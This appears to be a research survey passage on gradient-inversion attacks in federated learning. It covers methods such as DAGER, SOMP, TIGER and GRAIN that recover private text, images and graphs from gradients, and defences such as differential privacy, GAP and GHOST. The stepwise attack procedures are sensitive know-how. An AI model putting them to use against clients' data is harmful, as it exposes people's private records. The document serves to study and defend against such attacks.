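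This is good evidence that gradient matching fails, but weaker evidence that the gradient hides the image. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 photograph into 196 patches of 768 numbers and passes each through the same linear layer, so that layer's weight gradient has a rank of at most 196 out of a possible 768. With a precise enough gradient, a server that already had a candidate photograph could check whether the photograph's patches lay in the gradient's row space, even though gradient matching returned only noise. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) also cites an earlier attack that recovered a transformer's input exactly from a batch of one.

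An attack may also fail because it was badly tuned or lacked useful information. The attack on YOLOv8-nano in inference mode produced a blank image at ordinary precision. It worked only with high-precision arithmetic, because the gradient distance varied by about one part in ten billion. GradViT reconstructed 224 × 224 photographs from the gradients of vision transformers with help from a separate pretrained network. Valadi and colleagues excluded such help because a server may lack suitable data. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained a model on auxiliary data to map gradients back to inputs, which broke defences that had seemed effective.

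Du and colleagues wrote that an honest server could use algebra to reconstruct only a single image from a shallow model. SPEAR exceeds that limit by reconstructing batches of 20. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists further extensions to large batches and to information gathered over several rounds.

For a hospital deciding whether to join a federation, its own model matters more than the general trend. Valadi and colleagues tested only one target image per setting. They warn that common medical-imaging models, which are often small and use low-resolution images, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Their results are strong evidence that a large, modern classifier trained on ordinary photographs resists gradient matching, but they do not show that a small X-ray model is safe.

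### What belongs to the layer and what to images

The division, the rank limit and the row-space check need only a linear layer, whatever its inputs represent. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) uses the same factorisation for language models. SPEAR also needs a ReLU and fewer records than the layer has neurons or input values. On census records in batches of 16, it recovered every categorical field, while an earlier attack designed for tables recovered 97%.

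The limit on batch size depends on the data. A batch can hold thousands of images with 3,072 values each before their span fills the whole space, but fewer than 20 records from a table with 20 numerical columns. The malicious attacks avoid this limit by isolating records one at a time.

Gradient matching, like the pixel search, suits images and numerical tables but not tokens or links. Total variation suits only images, because neighbouring columns in a table need not have similar values. An attacker can also see when a reconstructed photograph blends two faces, but a blend of two patients' ages and blood pressures may look like an ordinary third patient. For tables, the attacker therefore needs a certificate like the one Diana and colleagues provide.

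## Recovering text and graphs from gradients

An attacker can apply gradient matching to text by adjusting the tokens' embeddings instead of pixels. As in model inversion, the search often ends at vectors that match no token, and it tends to find the right words in the wrong order. Because the vocabulary is finite, the attacker can instead test every token against the gradient. This works far better, and a similar test recovers small graphs.

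### Gradient matching on tokens

*TAG* (2021) applied gradient matching to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues had compared gradients by squared distance, and TAG added a second measure of the difference. It recovered up to 88.9% of the tokens in CoLA, a collection of short English sentences, and did better with smaller vocabularies and shorter texts.

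Word order is harder to recover than the words themselves. BERT, a common target, adds a position embedding to each token's embedding, and the token embedding dominates the sum. Moving a word therefore changes the gradient much less than replacing it, so the gradient gives the search little information about where each word belongs.

*LAMP* (2022) alternates between adjusting the embeddings and rearranging the tokens. It scores each arrangement partly by its perplexity under GPT-2, which is lower for more predictable text. This helps with ordinary prose but can mislead the attacker. If "man bites dog" and "dog bites man" produce nearly the same gradient, the second will probably have lower perplexity, even if the client wrote the first.

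*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2025) reports that these attacks also relied on conditions that made them easier. Researchers had switched off dropout, which disables random units at each training step. With dropout on, even the correct text produces a gradient that doesn't match the observed one unless the attacker knows which units were off. LAMP also needed the exact length of every text.

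Feng and colleagues' attack, GRAB, searches for the pattern of disabled units along with the text. It then orders the tokens with a beam search, which extends several partial arrangements one token at a time and keeps the best. Padding tokens allow the length to vary. GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the private text, and it improved most on LAMP when dropout was on and the embedding layer was frozen.

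Freezing the embedding layer matters because its gradient can reveal which words were in the batch without any search. In many models, a token's row of that gradient is nonzero only if the token was in the batch. The leak is less direct in models that use the same matrix for input and output, because predicting the next token gives almost every row a nonzero gradient.

### Testing every token in the vocabulary

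*DAGER* (2024) presents an attack that avoids gradient matching. A passage of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has only 960,000 possible token-position pairs, so the attacker can test them all.

The test is the same row-space check that can rule out candidate images. Here it uses the query projection, a linear layer at the start of each attention layer in a transformer that multiplies every token's vector by a weight matrix. If the batch has fewer tokens than each vector has dimensions, the gradient's row space is normally the span of the batch's token vectors.

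Suppose each vector has three numbers, and (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) span the row space. In every vector in this space, the third number equals the sum of the first two.

| Token's vector | Sum of first two numbers | Third number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | Fail |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Fail |

Only the first two tokens are in the batch. A token at (1, 1, 2) would also pass even if it were not in the batch, but real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so an unrelated token would almost never pass by chance.

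If the batch also contains the token at (1, 0, 0), the three vectors are independent and span the whole three-dimensional space. Every token in the vocabulary then passes the test, so the attacker learns nothing from it. A long text or a large batch makes the test fail in the same way.

If a model's vectors have 768 numbers, the attacker can therefore reliably test batches of fewer than 768 tokens, such as 47 texts of 16 tokens each. With 4,096 numbers, the attacker can test 255 such texts at once, so larger models are more exposed in this respect.

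Rounding errors can push a correct vector slightly outside the computed row space, so DAGER measures the distance between a candidate $z$ and its projection $Pz$ onto that space:

$$d(z) = \lVert z - Pz \rVert.$$

It accepts the candidate if the distance is below a small threshold. In the example, the rejected tokens are at distances of about 1.15 and 0.58.

### From tokens to sentences

The test gives the attacker a set of possible tokens for each position, but doesn't show which ones belong to the same text. In a decoder model such as GPT-2, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. DAGER can therefore test the beginnings of sentences:

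1. The attacker starts with the tokens that passed at position 1.
2. The attacker extends each beginning with every token that passed at the next position, and runs the result through the model's first block of layers.
3. The attacker tests the new token's representation against the row space of the query gradient in the second block, and keeps the beginnings that pass.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until no beginning can grow any further.

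Suppose a batch contains "the patient recovered" and "a nurse called". The two possible tokens at each of the three positions can form eight sentences. The attacker tests "the patient", "the nurse", "a patient" and "a nurse", keeps the two real beginnings, and extends only those. For 16 texts of 16 tokens, with a different token from each text at every position, this takes 3,840 tests, compared with about $10^{19}$ for trying every combination.

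An encoder such as BERT has no such shortcut, because each token's representation depends on the whole text. DAGER therefore searches exhaustively, using heuristics to keep the search manageable. Some newer encoders add position information only after the query projection, so the first test doesn't reveal positions either. Kalikman and colleagues calculate that this leaves about $10^{35}$ possible arrangements for two texts of 16 tokens.

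DAGER recovered text almost perfectly from the gradients of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and BERT, with batches of up to 128 texts. Its ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, which measure overlap in single tokens and adjacent pairs, were above 0.99 out of 1. DAGER doesn't rely on the text being fluent, so an account number is no safer than a common phrase. However, when a client trains a decoder to predict the next token, the last token of each text has no target, so DAGER cannot recover it from the query gradient.

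### Several long texts in one gradient

Li and Li designed SOMP for batches of several long texts, where DAGER becomes less reliable. SOMP treats the observed gradient as a sum of contributions from a small number of texts:

1. The attacker ranks tokens by how well they fit the gradients of separate attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, and keeps the best ones.
2. A beam search combines these tokens into candidate sentences, favouring those that fit the second layer's gradient and that the language model finds fluent.
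3. The attacker calculates the gradient that each candidate would produce and selects the one most closely aligned with the observed gradient. After subtracting its estimated contribution, the attacker looks for the best match to the remainder, and continues until there is one sentence for each text in the batch.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores out of 100 for attacks on GPT-J, a decoder with 6 billion parameters. IMDB consists of film reviews, which Li and Li cut to 512 tokens.

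| Attack | CoLA, 1 text | CoLA, 8 texts | IMDB, 1 text | IMDB, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 68.6 | 12.6 | 31.9 | 1.3 |
| GRAB | 84.7 | 53.5 | 46.1 | 19.7 |
| DAGER | 100.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 | 69.3 |
| SOMP | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.5 | 88.4 |

The comparison may be unfair to LAMP and GRAB, which were designed mainly for encoders. DAGER scored almost perfectly on one review, so length alone isn't the obstacle. Eight full-length reviews would have 4,096 tokens, the number at which the row-space test fails for GPT-J. But DAGER's score had fallen to 88.5 with four reviews, so this limit cannot explain the whole decline. Li and Li found that DAGER often repeated plausible words or merged texts with similar openings.

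SOMP's lead over DAGER on eight reviews is larger on a stricter measure, 73.5 to 39.2. The paper labels these figures ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another. ROUGE-L measures the longest shared sequence of tokens. With either measure, a reconstruction can score high and still contain a serious error. In one case, SOMP changed "indifferent" to "different", which reverses the reviewer's meaning.

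Extra local training did little to protect the text. On GPT-2, SOMP still recovered text with a ROUGE-1 score of about 95 after clients had trained for ten passes over their data. SPEAR++ had similar success with images after many local steps.

### Noisy or rounded gradients

DAGER's yes-or-no test is sensitive to small disturbances in the gradient, because they can move a correct token past the threshold. Kalikman and colleagues' attack, TIGER, instead searches for vectors as close as possible to the row spaces of several layers. For each token, it minimises

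$$\sum_{l=1}^{15} \left\lVert \frac{h_l}{\lVert h_l \rVert} - P_l \frac{h_l}{\lVert h_l \rVert} \right\rVert^2,$$

where $h_l$ is the token's representation as it enters layer $l$, and $P_l$ projects onto the row space of that layer's query gradient. Dividing by the length of $h_l$ prevents the search from reducing the distance simply by shrinking the vector. At the end, the attacker picks the nearest token in the vocabulary.

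TIGER therefore returns to a continuous search, but with a better target that doesn't require reproducing the whole gradient. Evidence from 15 layers can make up for errors in any one of them. For decoders, TIGER recovers one token at a time, trying 500 random starting points for each.

Kalikman and colleagues added random noise to the gradients of Gemma 3 4B, a decoder from Google. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for texts of 16 tokens.

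| Standard deviation of noise | DAGER, 1 text | TIGER, 1 text | DAGER, 8 texts | TIGER, 8 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 0 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 0 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 0 | 19.4 |

Storing the gradients in BF16, a common 16-bit format, had a similar effect. TIGER's score on four texts fell from 99.1 to 94.5, while DAGER's fell to zero. The zeros may exaggerate DAGER's weakness, because Kalikman and colleagues set its first threshold at 0.00001, and a looser threshold might have kept some of the correct tokens. The noise was also mild, since in a separate test a model's accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed until the noise was more than ten times the table's largest amount.

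On encoders, TIGER has to adjust all the tokens together. It also requires the recovered vectors to span the whole row space, because otherwise several reconstructions can converge on the same text. Without this requirement, all four reconstructions were copies of the same text in three out of ten attacks.

With 16 texts of 16 tokens each, TIGER scored 60.3 on the encoder EmbeddingGemma, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. On a single longer text of 128 tokens, TIGER found most of the words but often misplaced them, scoring 82.1 on ROUGE-1 but only 43.8 on ROUGE-L. The attack also assumes that the server knows the number of texts and their lengths, and it still loses its signal when the batch has as many tokens as each vector has numbers.

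### When the attacker is another client

The attacks so far assume that the server sees each client's gradient separately. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) consider a weaker attacker, an ordinary client that follows the protocol and receives the same updated models as everyone else. From these models and its own contribution, it can work out the average gradient of the other clients.

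That average usually covers too many tokens for DAGER's test to work. Shrikanth and colleagues recover some sentences, remove their estimated contribution, and search the remainder for more. In small tests with 256 tokens, they recovered more than 90% of the sentences exactly. They report recovering up to 80.2% from averages that covered up to four times as many tokens as each vector has numbers. Averaging over several clients therefore doesn't guarantee privacy, even from other participants.

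The attack recovered fewer sentences as the number of texts grew, and eventually none. It also did worse on longer texts. The main results had no false reconstructions, but about a third of the accepted reconstructions were wrong in a test with texts of up to 96 tokens. The full method works on models that run two parts of each block in parallel, and a reduced version was less reliable on GPT-2. Every level of noise that Shrikanth and colleagues tested prevented exact recovery, though some text might still have been partly recoverable.

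DAGER and SOMP recovered no exact sentences in these experiments, even with few tokens. For DAGER, the missing last token is enough to explain many of the failures, because an exact match requires every token. SOMP's result is harder to explain, because Li and Li reported high scores for it. Shrikanth and colleagues had to write their own version of SOMP, so differences in implementation could have contributed.

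### Building a graph from small neighbourhoods

*GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) extends DAGER's test to graph neural networks. In the attack, also called GRAIN, each client computes a gradient on a small graph, such as a molecule, and the server tries to recover both the nodes' features and the links between nodes.

GRAIN requires discrete features and fewer nodes than each layer's vectors have numbers. It normally also relies on each node's features including its degree, which is the number of links it has. The attack has three stages:

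1. The attacker lists possible combinations of features, such as atom type and number of bonds, and tests them against the first layer's gradient. To keep the list manageable, the attacker tests a few features at a time and adds more for the combinations that survive.
2. The attacker attaches surviving nodes to one another to form possible neighbourhoods. For each neighbourhood, the attacker calculates the central node's embedding after one layer and tests it against the next layer's gradient. Neighbourhoods that pass can then grow by another link and undergo another test.
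3. The attacker joins overlapping neighbourhoods until every node has the right number of links, then checks whether the finished graph produces the client's gradient. If it doesn't, the attacker goes back and tries another way of joining them.

Ethanol, for example, is a chain of two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom if we leave out the hydrogen. Suppose the first test finds a carbon with one bond, a carbon with two and an oxygen with one. The carbon with two bonds then has six possible pairs of neighbours, if the attacker allows both neighbours to be of the same kind. Ideally, only the pair of the other carbon and the oxygen passes the second test. Both of those atoms have just one bond, so the molecule is complete.

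GRAIN, which recovers graphs, uses the same row-space test as DAGER, which recovers text, and also adds context one layer at a time. In a decoder, the attacker can extend the start of a text until it is complete, because the last token's representation depends on every token before it. In a graph network, a node's embedding after two layers depends only on nodes within two links, so the attacker has to join separate neighbourhoods. Nodes also have no numbered positions to show where each neighbourhood belongs.

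Message passing can also make the test miss a node. Suppose a graph has two linked nodes with features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the model averages each node's features with its neighbour's. Both averages are (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the row space contains only multiples of (1, 1, 0), and neither node passes. More generally, the test can miss a node in a GCN when the node's neighbourhood average is linearly dependent on the others. This seldom happens with a GAT, because it learns different weights for different links.

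### Results on molecules and social networks

Drencheva and colleagues tested GRAIN on molecules from Tox21 and on pieces of up to 40 nodes from the citation network CiteSeer and the social network Pokec. The table shows the percentage of graphs that GRAIN recovered exactly, with every feature and link correct.

| Dataset | GCN | GAT |
|---|---|---|
| Tox21 (molecules) | 68% | 75% |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 20% | 61% |
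| Pokec (friendships) | 15% | 79% |

Gradient matching recovered at most 2% of the graphs exactly in any of these tests, even when the attacker already knew the true links. The difference between GCN and GAT fits the way averaging can hide nodes.

On GCNs, GRAIN recovered 81.9% of molecules with up to 15 non-hydrogen atoms, 43.6% of those with 16 to 25, and 5.1% of larger ones. Drencheva and colleagues attribute the decline for larger molecules to their 15-minute limit on joining neighbourhoods, so an attacker with more time might recover more of them.

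The choice of graph also affects the joining stage. Two papers in CiteSeer almost never contain exactly the same keywords, so when two neighbourhoods contain nodes with identical features, the attacker can assume that these nodes represent the same paper. Exact recovery against a GAT on CiteSeer fell from 61% to 44% without this assumption, and to 32% when the attacker didn't know the node degrees. A molecule may contain many identical carbon atoms, so the attacker has to consider more ways of joining the pieces.

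Starting training from an already trained model reduced exact recovery on Tox21 from 68% to 49%. None of the experiments attacked a whole social network. With the 300-dimensional embeddings that Drencheva and colleagues used, the row-space test would fail on a graph of 300 or more nodes.

### Gradient matching for links

*FedGIG* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts gradient matching to graphs. The attack adjusts a value for each possible link, makes the adjacency matrix symmetric, and keeps only each node's strongest links. It gradually reduces the number of links allowed and converts the remaining values to 0 or 1. A separate model, trained on other molecules, then fills in common patterns such as rings and chains. This model plays the same role as a generative prior in attacks on images.

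On five sets of molecules, FedGIG correctly classified between 89% and 94% of pairs of atoms as linked or unlinked. Accuracy is as misleading here as it is for other graphs, because guessing that a molecule with 20 atoms and 20 bonds has no bonds would be correct for 89% of pairs.

The Jaccard score is more informative. It divides the number of correctly recovered links by the number that appear in either the true graph or the reconstruction. FedGIG scored between 0.43 and 0.56. For a molecule with 20 bonds, a score of 0.43 could mean that the attack found about 12 of them and added 8 false ones.

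GRAIN's 68% exact recovery on Tox21 is much more impressive than FedGIG's result, although the two studies used different models and measures. FedGIG has no strict limit on the number of nodes because it doesn't depend on a row-space test. However, its reconstructions may follow common chemical patterns rather than the client's molecule. This bias would probably most affect unusual compounds, which a company might most want to keep secret.

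### Continuous node features

If node features are continuous, such as sensor readings, GRAIN has no finite list of candidates. The row space still limits the possible features, but it contains infinitely many points.

Rounding the readings makes the list of candidates finite, but it is usually still far too long to test. GRAIN normally saves work by testing a few features at a time, which may not help with numerical features. If a graph has ten nodes with independent readings, their values for any ten features usually span the whole space, so every combination of values passes a test of ten features or fewer. A useful test would then need at least eleven features, which already have $10^{22}$ combinations if each can take 100 values.

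The attacker could fall back on gradient matching, or try to separate the records with an algebraic method such as SPEAR if the network meets SPEAR's conditions. The problem is much easier if the attacker already has the nodes' features, for example from public profiles. Those features then form a finite list of candidates, however precise their values are, and the attacker only has to recover the links, which are always discrete.

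## Which defences carry over between images, text and graphs

Researchers judge most defences by how well they resist particular attacks. Differential privacy instead limits what an attacker can learn about one record from the trained model, whatever attack they use, including those nobody has invented yet. The definition applies to images, text and graphs, but what counts as one record differs between them, and so does the loss of accuracy.

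### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $X$ and $X'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{A}(X') \in S] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. The guarantee still holds after any later processing of the model, so an attacker can't get around it with more computing power.

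The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways. It clips each record's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length $C$, and it adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

$$\tilde{g} = \sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

If $C = 1$, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, is clipped to (0.6, 0.8). No record can then move the sum by more than $C$, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect. In federated learning, if the server adds the noise, the finished model is protected, but the server still sees each client's raw gradient and can try to invert it. To prevent that, clients have to add the noise before sending their gradients.

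*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) gives an upper bound on a membership attack's advantage:

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1 + 2\delta}{e^{\varepsilon} + 1}.$$

With a negligible $\delta$, the bound is 0.05 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.46 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 0.9993 at $\varepsilon = 8$. An attacker facing equal numbers of members and non-members can therefore be right at most 73% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$, but the limit rises to nearly 100% at $\varepsilon = 8$. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) similarly describes $\varepsilon$ values around 1 as giving intermediate protection and finds no worst-case protection at 10 or above.

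These figures assume independent records. If a hospital recruits whole families, an attacker may infer one person's membership from the combined effect of several relatives' records on the model, while the differential privacy guarantee limits only the effect of a single record. Dependence between records is also why Khosla concluded that an attack's measured advantage on a graph is not, in general, a valid lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

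### One image, one document or everything a person wrote

In photograph datasets, a record is usually one image. A person who appears in seven images gets weaker protection, because a strict guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one record becomes $7\varepsilon$ for seven. At $\varepsilon = 1$ per photograph, the bound on an attacker's advantage rises from 0.46 when the attacker asks about one photograph to 0.998 when the attacker asks about all seven together.

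Text has the same problem on a larger scale, since one person may have written thousands of messages. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues that the unit should be the user, because a guarantee for each text protects prolific writers less than others. It compares two ways to do this. The developer can either make the guarantee for each text strong enough to cover everything a user contributed, or run DP-SGD with users as the records, sampling a fixed number of gradients from each.

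*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) argues that protecting every sentence equally may be wasteful when most of an email contains nothing confidential. But protecting only the sensitive passages depends on screening that finds them all. The paper also shows that an attacker who can only query the model can exploit the passages that screening missed.

Differential privacy is practical for at least some language models. *VaultGemma* (2025) presents what it calls the largest openly released language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Tests detected no memorised text, but the model was less capable than models trained without differential privacy.

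### Removing one node from a graph

If each record is a whole molecule, DP-SGD works as it does for images. For a single large graph, the developer has to choose between edge-level privacy, which hides whether one link exists, and node-level privacy, which hides a node along with its features, label and links. Edge-level privacy is enough only if the features and labels are public or harmless.

DP-SGD relies on each record affecting only its own gradient, and message passing breaks that assumption. Suppose a two-layer model runs on a directed graph in which each node passes its features to at most 10 others. Removing one node can affect the outputs of up to 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 nodes, including its own. The removed node's clipped gradient disappears, which changes the sum of gradients by at most $C$. Each of the other 110 gradients may reverse direction, which changes the sum by up to $2C$.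 In the worst case, the sum moves by $221C$ instead of $C$, so the noise would have to be 221 times as large for the same protection.

A graph model can also leak private data after training, because it may look up a node's private neighbours every time it makes a prediction, whereas an image classifier no longer needs its training photographs. The graph model's predictions may therefore reveal private information even if its parameters are private.

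Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *GAP*, address both problems by adding noise to the message passing itself:

1. An encoder, trained without the links, turns each node's features into a short vector, which the method scales to length 1.
2. For each node, the method adds up the neighbours' vectors, adds Gaussian noise to the sum and scales the result back to length 1. It can repeat this to bring in information from more distant nodes.
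3. A classifier learns to predict labels from the stored noisy sums and never consults the links again.

Removing a one-way link changes one sum by a vector of length 1, so a moderate amount of noise can hide it. The noise doesn't have to be added again at every training step, so hundreds of steps weaken the edge-level guarantee no more than one would. If nodes can have up to 100 outgoing links, node-level privacy requires noise with 10 times the standard deviation, because removing one node can change 100 sums. The encoder and classifier also need to be trained with DP-SGD.

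An older approach randomises the links before training. In its simplest form, at $\varepsilon = 4$, it flips each entry of the adjacency matrix with a probability of about 1.8%. On the Facebook graph in the table, which has 26,406 people and 2.1 million entries for real links, this would add about 12.5 million false entries. Sajadmanesh and colleagues tested a version designed to add fewer. The table gives each method's accuracy at predicting Facebook users' class years, the communities of Reddit posts and the categories of Amazon products.

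| Method | What it protects | $\varepsilon$ | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP without noise | Nothing | – | 80.0% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| GAP | Links | 4 | 76.3% | 98.7% | 83.8% |
| Randomised links | Links | 4 | 50.4% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| Classifier that ignores links | Links | 0 | 50.8% | 82.4% | 71.1% |
| GAP | Nodes | 8 | 63.2% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| DP-SGD with one layer of message passing | Nodes | 8 | 37.2% | 60.5% | 27.5% |
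| DP-SGD, ignoring links | Nodes | 8 | 50.2% | 81.5% | 73.6% |

Randomising the links gave lower accuracy than ignoring them on two of the three graphs. GAP, which adds noise to the sum over each node's neighbours, lost the least accuracy on Reddit, where nodes have the most links, because the same noise matters less in a larger sum. A sparse graph would be harder to protect. On Amazon, GAP's node-level version was only about 4 points more accurate than a private classifier that ignored the links.

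The noise also stopped the membership attack that Sajadmanesh and colleagues tried. On Facebook, the attack's AUC fell from 0.817 without noise to 0.527 at $\varepsilon = 16$, although the formal bound at that value permits an almost perfect attack. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the attack trained a classifier on a shadow model's outputs, an approach that did much worse than BASE in the experiments of Lassila and colleagues. AUC is also an average, so a low value doesn't rule out that a few people are still exposed.

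### What a guarantee about one record leaves exposed

Differential privacy limits only what one record adds to a model. An attacker can still learn patterns shared by many patients, such as the link between dose and genotype that the warfarin attack used or the typical chest X-ray for a disease, because removing any one patient's file would hardly change them.

Face classifiers are a harder case because the class representative is a likeness of one person. A differential privacy guarantee for each photograph still lets the model learn what the person's photographs have in common. A guarantee for each person would prevent that, but it would also keep the classifier from recognising them reliably. Suppose a model trained without Ana's photographs would pick her name from 1,000 with probability 0.1%. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a model trained with them could recognise her at most 0.27% of the time.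 The survey by Zhou and colleagues reports that, in experiments, differential privacy may not stop this kind of inversion without a substantial loss of accuracy.

Repeated text causes a similar problem. If 100 people each forward an email containing the same phone number, a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per person weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$ for all the copies together. Defining the guarantee per user doesn't help because the copies belong to different users. The developer would have to find and remove the duplicates first.

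### Regularisation and coarser outputs

Developers often can't accept the drawbacks of a formal guarantee, so they use defences supported only by experiments. Regularisation, the least demanding of these, cut the share of CIFAR-10 training examples that LiRA identified from 10.3% to 2.7%, but it has been less effective against attacks on text and graph links.

Zhou and colleagues describe a test on language models with secrets planted in the training text. It measured each secret's "exposure", a score that rises by one each time the secret's rank among the possible alternatives halves. Dropout, penalties on large parameters and early stopping did not change exposure. DP-SGD lowered it from 31.0 to 2.8, roughly from the top one in 2 billion to the top one in 7, but raised the test loss by 8%.

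Link stealing can work without any overfitting. *GRID* (Lou, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested dropout as a defence on Citeseer, and the attack still found more than 70% of the links at every setting.

Returning less detailed outputs needs no retraining, but it helps little if the attacker has the parameters or training gradients. Strong inversion attacks on image classifiers are possible even when the model returns only a label. A milder option is to pass the confidence scores through a network that makes them vary less between inputs. In one experiment on faces, this raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.0114 to 0.0448 and reduced the classifier's accuracy by less than 0.4%. A related defence adds noise chosen to mislead an inversion model, but Zhou and colleagues report that much of its benefit disappeared when the attacker adapted to it. For language models, developers can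 raise the sampling temperature or restrict which tokens the model may choose. Both make hidden prompts harder to recover, but the studies in the survey did not measure the effect on the quality of the replies.

Adding noise to each output separately works better for images than for graphs, where the attacker compares two outputs. GRID therefore chooses the noise based on the graph's links. It selects a set of nodes that touches most of the links, then adjusts their confidence scores until neighbours' scores are about as similar as those of nodes three links apart. The noise never changes the top label, so accuracy stays the same.

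On Citeseer, GRID lowered the AUC from 0.965 to 0.732 for an attack that uses only the model's outputs and a shadow dataset. For the same average change to the scores, it left the attacker with 63% of the links, while five other defences, including GAP, left between 79% and 92%. Matching defences by score change favours GRID, because retraining a model changes its scores even if the new ones are just as good. Unlike GRID, GAP also offers a guarantee against untested attacks.

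Lou and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained a classifier to treat nodes three links apart as linked. On Citeseer, this raised the AUC of their strongest attack from 0.711 to 0.792, which means the attacker ranked the pairs better than before. They point out that the attack's precision fell below 60%, but precision, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold.

### Changing what an embedding contains

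Adding noise to a released embedding works in much the same way for a face, a sentence or a node. On the Cora citation graph, a defence called GRASP lowered the AUC of a link reconstruction attack from 0.958 to 0.748, while node classification accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 87.5%. The noise has to stay the same when a query is repeated, because an attacker who averages 100 replies with fresh noise reduces the noise tenfold.

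Another defence for text replaces the first number in each embedding with a code for the language. This cut the reconstructed text's word overlap with the original, measured by BLEU score, from 61.6 to 4.7 without affecting search quality. The protection is probably fragile because nearly all of the embedding is unchanged, so an attacker could train a new decoder on embeddings altered in the same way. The defence was already far weaker on multilingual encoders.

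Another approach trains the model to keep less private information. BiDO, designed for images, penalises statistical dependence between the inputs and the model's internal features, and rewards dependence between those features and the labels. On CelebA faces, it lowered the KEDMI attack's success rate by more than 29 percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by about 6. Eguard applies a similar idea to text embeddings, training an extra network to remove information about the wording. An inversion attack then recovered only about 4% of the text, and the embeddings kept over 98% of their performance on other tasks.

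In *Beyond Homophily*, Zhou and colleagues adapt the idea to graphs with MC-GPB. It penalises information about the adjacency matrix at every layer, limits how much each layer depends on the one before, and randomly drops links during training. On Cora, it lowered the AUC of a simple similarity attack from 0.766 to 0.706, and accuracy fell by 3%. With the same settings, accuracy on a network of US airports fell by 16.8%. Accuracy probably falls because a graph model uses the links to predict the labels, so MC-GPB removes some of the information the model needs.

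The principle therefore transfers to all three kinds of data, but how well it works depends heavily on the setting. LoFt, which limits the rank of an image model's features, cut one attack's success rate from 82.2% to 13.0%, but the attack succeeded 77.8% of the time when the features had 512 dimensions.

### Replacing tokens before training

None of these output and embedding defences protects the gradients that a client sends in federated learning. Discarding most of the gradient, one defence proposed for that setting, weakens gradient matching but fails against attacks that use the row space. DAGER still reconstructed Enron emails perfectly after 99% of GPT-2's gradient was randomly removed.

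Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, change the text instead. Their method, GHOST, works in two steps:

1. For each token, the client lists the 70 tokens with the closest embeddings and removes any that seem to share its meaning, such as other forms of the same word.
2. From the remaining tokens, the client picks replacements that keep the model's internal activations as close as possible to those for the original text.

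The client then trains on the altered text. In one example, a sentence about a compromise that ends six months of stalled negotiations becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". DAGER's ROUGE-1 score on the Enron emails fell from 1.00 to 0.04. The defence also reduced model performance. GPT-2's perplexity on the original emails rose from 11.1 to 19.1, and the accuracy of a BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative fell from 92% to 82%.

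GHOST doesn't hide the altered text, which DAGER may still recover in full. Its protection depends on how hard the substitutions are to reverse, and the example keeps some hints of the original, such as "concluded" for "ends". Feng and colleagues gave an attacker the complete altered text and all the method's settings, and the best of five strategies reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.29. Their proposed proof that substitution defeats gradient inversion gives only an upper limit on how much the gradient changes, so it can't establish that the change is large. An attacker with a better model of how the substitutions work might recover more.

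The method suits text because a large vocabulary contains many tokens with similar embeddings and different meanings. Molecules have only a few common types of atom, and replacing one may change the property the model is supposed to predict. Small changes to an image's pixels leave it recognisable, so the client would need a different image that trains the model in nearly the same way. Feng and colleagues mention one such method, Refiner, but consider it impractical to run during training.
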